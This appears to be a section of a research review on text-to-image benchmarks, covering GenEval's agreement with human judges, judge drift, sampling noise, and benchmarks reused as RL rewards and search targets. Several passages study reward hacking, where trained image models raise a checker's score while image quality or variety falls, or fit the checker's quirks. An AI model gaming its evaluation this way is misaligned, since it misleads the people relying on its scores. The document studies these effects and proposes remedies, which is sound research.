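For judges that return a score instead of a verdict, researchers often use AUROC, which compares every correct image with every incorrect one. If two correct images score 0.9 and 0.6 and three incorrect ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the correct image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. AUROC needs no pass mark, but it depends only on the order of the scores. If a judge became stricter and scored every image 0.2 lower, the average score would fall by 0.2 but the AUROC would not change.

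### GenEval's original study

Ghosh and colleagues validated GenEval on 1,200 images, 400 each from Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and a search of real web images. Five crowdworkers annotated each image. They listed the objects they could see, gave the number, colours and positions of those named in the prompt, and rated the image's overall match to the prompt from 1 to 4. The 6,000 annotations cost $3,600.

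GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched their verdict 91% of the time. The table gives raw agreement by task, in per cent.

| Task | GenEval and annotators | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3 | 99.0 |
| Two objects | 79.9 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 82.3 | 90.1 |
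| Colours | 80.8 | 85.4 |
| Position | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Attribute binding | 79.9 | 85.3 |

GenEval's highest agreement with human judgement, 95.3% on the single-object task, is the least informative figure. Almost every image in that task was correct, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0. On the position task, GenEval's results matched people's judgements more often than those judgements matched one another.

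The researchers had tuned the counting and position rules on these same annotations, which could have inflated the results. When they chose the settings on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, agreement stayed at about 82% for both tasks.

GenEval already scored models somewhat lower than people did in 2023. People gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 57%, compared with GenEval's 50%, and gave IF-XL 72%, compared with 61%. The human scores came from only 100 of the 553 prompts, so part of the gap may come from a different mix of prompts.

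### The audit of December 2025

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight models released between 2022 and 2025. They used one image from each model for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, and for six of the models they added a second set made from rewritten prompts. Three people annotated each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations across the 14 sets.

The annotators answered yes or no to whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed. Only the first answer counted. The second question was included to stop people from marking an image as a mismatch because it was ugly. All three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the images. On the rest, one of the three possible pairs still agreed, so average agreement between two annotators was about 90%, slightly higher than in 2023.

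The gap in the table is the human score minus GenEval's, in percentage points. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Model | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten | GenEval, rewritten | Gap, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
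| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

GenEval scores were within about three points of human judgement for the two models that came out before the benchmark, but the gap later widened to 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Qwen-Image scored six points higher than Gemini on GenEval, even though people rated Gemini slightly higher.

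The initial gap between human and GenEval scores is less certain than the table suggests. Ghosh and colleagues found that people scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 seven points higher than GenEval did, while the later audit found that they scored it slightly lower. If the earlier figures are more accurate, the gap grew from roughly 7 points to 11, rather than from nearly zero.

#### Why the gap grew

Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for GenEval's growing disagreement with human judgement, which they attribute to a change in the images. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs and has stayed fixed, while newer models produce images that it handles less well.

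Some of the growth would appear even if the checker's error rates never changed. Let h be the share of images that people accept, a the share of those that the checker wrongly fails, and b the share of incorrect images that it wrongly passes. Then

gap = a × h − b × (1 − h)

With a weak model, false passes offset false failures, as with Checker B. A strong model produces few incorrect images for the checker to pass by mistake, so nearly every checker error lowers the model's score. Constant rates of a = 20% and b = 19%, chosen to fit the audit, give gaps of −2.4 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3.1 for Stable Diffusion XL and 17.3 for Gemini, almost exactly matching the audit. They also imply agreement of about 80% on every model, close to the 2023 figure of 83%.

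But constant error rates don't fully explain the gaps between GenEval's scores and human judgement. They predict a gap of 17 points for Qwen-Image, whose actual gap was 11, and they also predict too large a gap for Bagel and for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. With rewritten prompts, people rejected 5.2% of Qwen-Image's pictures, so false passes cannot exceed 5.2% of all its images. Its gap was 7.6 points, so false failures cannot exceed 7.6 + 5.2 = 12.8%. For Gemini, false failures must be at least 14.6%. GenEval's checker therefore wrongly failed a larger share of Gemini's pictures than of Qwen-Image's, and applying the same correction to every model's score would not fix the ranking.

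#### Saturation behind the drift

With rewritten prompts, the four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art scored between 94.8% and 96.7% by human judgement. On 553 images, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 to 0.9 points, so the benchmark can hardly separate the models even with people as judges. It was saturated well before the audit, because Flux.1-dev, one of the four, dates from August 2024.

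GenEval's drift from human judgement hid how close the benchmark was to saturation. It scored these four models between 79.6 and 87.2, which seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. GenEval 2 changes both the prompts and the checker, because a better detector alone would have shown that the benchmark was nearly saturated, and harder prompts scored by the old detector would have given unreliable results.

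### Checking only the failures

*EPIC*, first posted in May 2026, includes an audit of individual GenEval verdicts. GenEval's checker judged 2,212 images and failed 227 of them, but GPT-5.5 passed 190 of those 227. The table breaks the failures down by task.

| Task | Failed by GenEval | Passed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 (83%) |
| Colours | 41 | 29 (71%) |
| Counting | 41 | 35 (85%) |
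| Position | 36 | 32 (89%) |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 (100%) |
| Single object | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| All | 227 | 190 (84%) |

Many of the disputed failures are simple detection errors, such as a stop sign or baseball bat reported as "not found" in a picture that contains one. Others are harder to judge, such as when the prompt asks for a red apple and the colour check returns pink.

If GPT-5.5 was right about all 190 images, EPIC's GenEval score would rise from 90.0% to about 98.4%. But that assumes all 1,985 images that GenEval passed were also correct, and nobody checked those. If 5% of them were wrong, the 99 false passes would cancel about half of the correction. Under the same assumptions as the 98.4% score, GenEval failed 190 of 2,175 correct images, or about 9%, so the audit doesn't mean that it fails 84% of correct images.

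An audit has to sample both passes and failures to measure how often a checker wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects. The same researchers did this for EPIC's internal checker, using 1,000 of its 32,510 recorded decisions about single requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each requirement without seeing the checker's verdict. By its judgements, 91.7% of the requirements the checker had accepted were met, but the checker had accepted only 61.8% of all those that were met. For requirements about actions, it had accepted only 36.7% of those that were met. Auditing only the rejections would have shown that the checker was too strict, but not how often its acceptances were correct.

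### VLM judges also age

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen judges on GenEval 2: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). They calculated each judge's AUROC for each of the eight image models.

With VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, the judges did well on images from models released before them and progressively worse on images from later ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, which asks about each atom separately. Kamath and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar image style affects a judge less when the question is simple. A judge asked whether a picture shows "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has to assess seven atoms at once. If it only has to count the cows, the rest of the scene matters less, and a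 mistake affects one answer out of seven.

This explanation is plausible but untested, and the measurements have limits. People judged about 400 of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images and found only 2.5% entirely correct, so that model's AUROC depends on about ten correct images. All eight image models predate Qwen3-VL, the judge that GenEval 2 recommends, so the results don't show whether Qwen3-VL will become less accurate on images from newer models. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may drift in the same way over a longer period.

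### Open or closed judges

Researchers can download an open judge, keep the exact version and rerun it years later, but the provider of a closed judge can change or withdraw it. Kamath and colleagues point out that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o once, in August 2025, although several benchmarks use it as a judge.

Using a fixed version guarantees a repeatable score, but that score may still be wrong. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses two open judges to score three image models on half of GenEval 2's prompts, combining each judge's answers in the same way.

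| Image model | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-38B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 | 50.4 | 16.5 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 23.5 | 40.9 | 17.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 | 35.4 | 15.8 |

The two judges rank the three models in the same order, and their scores differ by a nearly constant amount, so either judge could be used to compare these models. The absolute scores are hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave them.

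The judges may agree about what is in the pictures and still give different scores. For example, two judges might each give six of an image's seven atoms a probability of 0.98. If one judge gives the last atom 0.02, its geometric mean is 0.56. If the other gives it 0.20, its mean is 0.78. Both rate the atom as probably missing, but their scores differ by 22 points. Plain yes/no verdicts avoid this sensitivity. Hu and colleagues compared three closed judges on GenOlympiad's questions, and the judges gave nearly the same answers.

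A closed judge is most justified when open judges can't handle the task, as with subtle actions or unusual layouts. But a better-known model isn't always a better judge, and on GenEval 2, GPT-4o agreed with people less closely than the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did. For a benchmark that people will use for years, a fixed open judge seems the better default, with a stronger closed model used occasionally for comparison. Either kind needs to be checked against fresh human labels on images from new models. If researchers also keep the old images, they can rescore them when they change the judge, which shows whether a change in scores comes from the models or the judge.

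### Sampling error and seed noise

Even a perfect checker would give a slightly different score with different prompts or seeds. If a model passes a share p of n independent prompts, with one image each, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nano Banana Pro's strict score on GenOlympiad is 23.9%. If all 801 prompts were scored, the standard error would be √(0.239 × 0.761/801) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval would run from 20.9% to 26.9%. GenOlympiad leaves out tasks that its checker cannot settle, so the actual sample is smaller. With 700 scored tasks, for example, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

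This formula treats the prompts as a sample from all prompts of the same kind. If the prompts stay fixed and only the seed changes, the score varies less, because some prompts succeed or fail almost every time. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 twice, 702 of the 801 tasks got the same score both times, and the overall strict score changed by 0.7 points.

Two models tested on the same prompts can be compared more precisely than their separate standard errors imply, because only the prompts on which their verdicts differ contribute to the difference in scores. Four images of one prompt provide less information than one image from each of four prompts, since a hard prompt tends to cause failures in all four images.

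Soft-TIFA scores are averages of probabilities, not pass rates, so researchers have to measure their variation. *EPIC* reports results for five seeds on 240 GenEval 2 prompts:

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein], one image | 35.7 | 1.9 |
| RAISE, an earlier refinement method | 49.4 | 2.6 |
| EPIC | 65.9 | 2.3 |

EPIC beat RAISE with every seed, and a 16-point lead is far larger than this noise. A two-point lead from a single run would not be convincing.

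*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* scored the same trained models twice with the same nominal seed, but small differences in numerical precision and batch size changed the images. From the differences between the two scores, the paper estimated noise of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2 [klein] with one image per prompt. Averaging four images per prompt halves this to 0.6 and 1.2 points.

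Adding images and prompts reduces only random error. With ten times as many prompts of the same kind, GenEval's score for Gemini would still differ from human judgement by about 17.7 points, and the narrower error bars would make the wrong score look more precise.

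## Benchmarks used as training rewards and search targets

A benchmark's checker scores how well an image matches its prompt, and that score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A detector with a few fixed rules is enough, because training requires only a number for each finished image. A checker can also guide a search at generation time, where a program generates several images and revises the best one.

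Using benchmarks as training rewards and as search targets has in both cases raised scores by 30 points or more. A higher score may mean that the model has become more capable, that it has been trained on prompts worded like the benchmark's, or that its images suit the automatic checker.

### One round of training

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method first developed for language models. In the general form given in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one round has four steps:

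1. The model generates a group of images for the same prompt, each from different starting noise.
2. The checker gives each image i a reward Rᵢ.
3. The program calculates each image's advantage, which is the distance of its reward from the group average in standard deviations: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).
4. An update to the model's weights makes images with positive advantages more likely and images with negative advantages less likely. A limit on each change stops one group from moving the model too far.

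Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four clocks", and four images show 4, 3, 5 and 2 clocks. If the reward is one minus the relative error, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.18, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four images had shown four clocks, all the advantages would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

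### Flow-GRPO

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to flow-matching models, the design behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. These models normally turn a given starting noise into a picture through fixed steps. Flow-GRPO adds random noise at each step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. This lets training explore variations and calculate how likely each step was. Flow-GRPO also uses 10 steps per training image instead of 40, which makes training over four times faster without lowering the final reward.

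The researchers trained separate versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for different tasks. For the composition version, they used GenEval's detector pipeline to compute the reward, with partial credit. This version's overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, its counting score from 0.50 to 0.95, and its position score from 0.24 to 0.99. For the text version, the prompts asked for a sign with given words, and the reward was one minus the character error rate, with a minimum of zero. Text accuracy, measured the same way, rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

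The training objective also penalizes departures from the original model. At each step, the penalty grows with the squared difference between the predictions of the trained and original models. The table shows how the penalty affects the quality of images generated from DrawBench prompts, as scored by other models. DeQA rates technical quality, and ImageReward predicts human preferences.

| Version | Task score | Aesthetics | DeQA | ImageReward |
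|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval reward, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval reward, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text reward, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text reward, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

The GenEval score was the same with and without the penalty, so it did not reflect the large drop in quality. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises at the expense of quality or variety.

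Images lost the most variety when Liu and colleagues used PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the reward. Without the penalty, different seeds gave nearly identical pictures in one style. The penalty prevented this, but training took longer and reward hacking still occurred on some prompts.

### SpatialReward

GenEval's rules only work on its own templates. SpatialReward, by Zhou and colleagues, extends rewards based on automatic checks to free-form prompts. A fine-tuned language model first splits the prompt into things the image must contain and things it must not. Detectors, OCR and depth estimation then check objects, counts, colours, orientation and text. The count reward is e^(−error), so an image that is one object off scores 0.37, however many objects the prompt specifies. Finally, a vision-language model uses the bounding boxes and check results to reason about the spatial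 relation and score it. The total reward is reduced if the image contains anything the prompt excludes.

The researchers used the Flow-GRPO method to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards on the same 100,000 spatial prompts. They created SpatRelBench, a benchmark of spatial relations and text placement.

| Reward | GenEval | SpatRelBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.23 |
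| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| PickScore | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| ImageReward | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| SpatialReward | 0.95 | 0.42 |

SpatialReward did best on both benchmarks, but its checks closely resemble the benchmarks' own, so neither is an independent test. The gains were much smaller on broader tests. Scores rose from 0.45 to 0.46 on WISE, which tests world knowledge, and from 83.96 to 84.08 on DPG, a set of detailed prompts. The aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.23. FLUX.1-dev improved slightly on all three measures.

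On the 2D and 3D spatial tasks of T2I-CompBench, the model trained with SpatialReward averaged 50.1%. Flow-GRPO had already raised the same base model from 33% to 50% on those tasks using the simpler GenEval reward. These results come from separate papers, but they suggest that the more elaborate reward added little on these tasks.

### Checking and revising at generation time

A search improves the output without changing the model. *RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to turn the prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, then produces eight images per round. In the first two rounds, four images come from the original prompt and four from a rewritten one. In later rounds, five come from rewritten prompts and three are edits of the best image so far.

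A scoring model picks the best image of each round. Vision tools describe it, locate its objects and estimate their depth, and the VLM uses this evidence to answer the checklist. Unmet requirements guide the next round. The search runs for two to four rounds and stops early if the image meets the main requirements.

RAISE increased FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.94, using an average of 18.6 images and 7.3 VLM calls per prompt. A single round of eight images produced most of the gain, reaching 0.89. Generating 32 images and picking the best, with no rewriting or editing, reached 0.85.

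RAISE revises its checklist during the search, so a misjudged image can change the search target. *EPIC* instead converts the prompt into a fixed list of requirements. It checks most of them with specialised tools, including the detector SAM 3 for counts, and marks each one as satisfied, uncertain or violated. If the problem is local, such as a wrong colour or a missing cup, EPIC edits the image. If the layout is wrong, it generates a new image from one of up to eight rewritten prompts. It stops when the image passes or after 32 generations and edits, and then returns the best attempt.

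The table compares the methods on the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein]. The GenEval 2 scores are geometric means, and the last two columns give the average resources used per GenEval 2 prompt.

| Method | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Images generated or edited | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 85.0 | 34.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Best of 32 | 96.4 | 41.6 | 32 | 153 |
| RAISE | 96.3 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 718 |
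| EPIC | 90.0 | 71.5 | 13.6 | 176 |

EPIC's lead over RAISE on GenEval 2 comes entirely from counting, where EPIC scored 85.0 and RAISE scored 68.5. RAISE did better on objects, attributes, positions and verbs. A search built around a good detector is naturally good at counting, and many GenEval 2 prompts contain several counts.

### Better images or a better fit to the test

Some of the gains are real improvements in capability. When people counted the objects, the Flow-GRPO model that Zhao and colleagues tested was nearly perfect up to four, so the detector's mistakes can't explain the result. But accuracy dropped sharply at five. Liu and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained on two to four objects and tested on five or six. Accuracy on these larger counts rose from 0.13 to 0.48, still far below accuracy on the trained range.

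Other skills also carried over to new objects and prompts. Training on 60 kinds of object raised the model's GenEval score on 20 kinds left out of that training from 0.64 to 0.90. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different prompts and checkers, the score for 2D relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and numeracy from 0.593 to 0.675. Texture, which the reward didn't cover, fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

The result for UnifiedReward supports the same conclusion. UnifiedReward scores the image as a whole, without GenEval's detector rules, yet training with it raised the GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.89.

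#### Learning the template

Flow-GRPO's training prompts for composition were generated with GenEval's scripts. The researchers removed the test prompts, including versions with the objects in reverse order, so the model couldn't memorise them. But the model still trained on the same sentence patterns as the test, and it trained most on the tasks where it was weakest, with seven position prompts for every colour prompt.

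*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* gives a clearer example of a gain limited to prompts like those used in training. One of its comparison methods trains a model on the difference between the user's prompt and the same prompt altered to describe the failed image. Trained this way on GenEval 2's prompts, which are short like GenEval's, Qwen-Image-2512 improved from 73.9 to 77.9 on GenEval but only from 82.9 to 83.0 on OneIG-Bench, which has more descriptive prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gained nearly five points on GenEval but lost half a point on OneIG-Bench.

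EPIC's results show a similar divide for search. On 600 natural-language prompts from UniGenBench++, EPIC scored 83.3%, compared with 81.1% for a single unrevised image and 85.2% for RAISE. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a blinded study, 25 volunteers compared images for the 200 DrawBench prompts. They preferred EPIC's image to the single unrevised one 54.1% of the time for matching the prompt and 51.3% for quality, with ties counted as half, but these differences weren't significant either.

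The volunteers didn't judge GenEval 2 images, so the study doesn't show that EPIC's gain on that benchmark is false. Part of the difference may come from how completely EPIC lists a prompt's requirements. According to an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, the list was complete for 97.6% of GenEval 2 prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench prompts.

#### Suiting the checker

A GenEval score of 0.95 is suspiciously high. In the audit by Kamath and colleagues, people accepted about 95% of the pictures Qwen-Image made from rewritten prompts, but GenEval passed only 87%. To score 0.95, a model probably has to draw pictures that are both correct and easy for GenEval's old detector to recognise.

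*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* showed this effect directly. Its colour judge accepted correct images from a model trained by reinforcement learning more often than correct images picked as the best of 16. A model can therefore score higher without producing more correct images. The images don't necessarily get worse, since a plain, clearly visible cup may suit people too, but the score becomes a poor basis for ranking trained models against untrained ones.

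Search can also raise scores on one checker more than on another. Picking the best of 32 images beat EPIC by six points on GenEval but lost to it by 30 on GenEval 2. Exploiting the GenEval 2 judge seems unlikely to be the main cause of EPIC's own gain. That judge is a Qwen3-VL model, and when the researchers replaced EPIC's specialised tools with a larger Qwen3-VL model, the score fell from 71.5 to 63.7. The comparison isn't exact, because the altered version also stopped much sooner.

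### Remedies

The simplest safeguard is to test with a judge that played no part in training. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* trained on half of GenEval 2's prompts and tested on the other half, using both the standard Qwen judge and InternVL3.5-38B, which comes from a different model family. Its main method, Hindsight Twins, raised Qwen-Image-2512's score by 11.4 points under the Qwen judge and 8.8 under InternVL. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the gains were 11.1 and 12.5. The improvements therefore don't seem to depend on one judge's errors.

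New prompts help only if they are of a different kind from the benchmark's. The same method raised Qwen-Image-2512's GenEval 2 score from 31.8 to 49.0 using 800 new training prompts that didn't overlap with the benchmark. The checkpoints trained on half of GenEval 2 gained only 1.2 points on OneIG-Bench, which is the better guide to performance on ordinary prompts.

Even a second judge will miss a fault that it isn't asked to check. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a VLM critic rewrites the prompt after a failure, and the image model learns from the rewrite. The researchers told the critic to add sunset light to every scene. One training method then raised Qwen-Image-2512's GenEval 2 score from 31.8 to 37.6 while putting sunset light in at least 82% of its images. The requirements don't mention lighting, so the sunset light didn't lower the score.

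Hindsight Twins avoids this by writing two versions of the critic's description, one with the correction and one with the observed error. The image model learns only from the difference between them, so sunset light mentioned in both has no effect on training. With the same critic, the model's score reached 49.3, and sunset light stayed about as rare as in the original model's images.

Changing the reward can also help. When Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty for excluded content from SpatialReward, the GenEval score fell from 95.2 to 90.5 and the T2I-CompBench spatial score from 50.1 to 45.9. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) rewards each atom separately and directs each reward to the part of the image it concerns. Yu and Lu compared this with Flow-GRPO using one combined GenEval 2 reward, with 2,048 training images for each method. The GenEval 2 scores below are averages over atoms, and Qwen-Image-Bench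 separately checks overall quality.

| Training | FLUX.2 [dev], GenEval 2 | FLUX.2 [dev], Qwen-Image-Bench | Qwen-Image-2512, GenEval 2 | Qwen-Image-2512, Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 50.7 |
| Flow-GRPO, combined reward | 84.5 | 52.7 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| CAST, separate rewards | 86.0 | 53.4 | 80.8 | 51.3 |

The combined reward improved scores only on GenEval 2, the benchmark that supplied it, while separate rewards improved scores on both GenEval 2 and Qwen-Image-Bench. The gains are small compared with Flow-GRPO's original results, partly because these models started at a higher level and the training was short. Yu and Lu kept the benchmark prompts out of training but used the same judge for training and for GenEval 2. The improvement on Qwen-Image-Bench is therefore more independent evidence, although it was less than one point.
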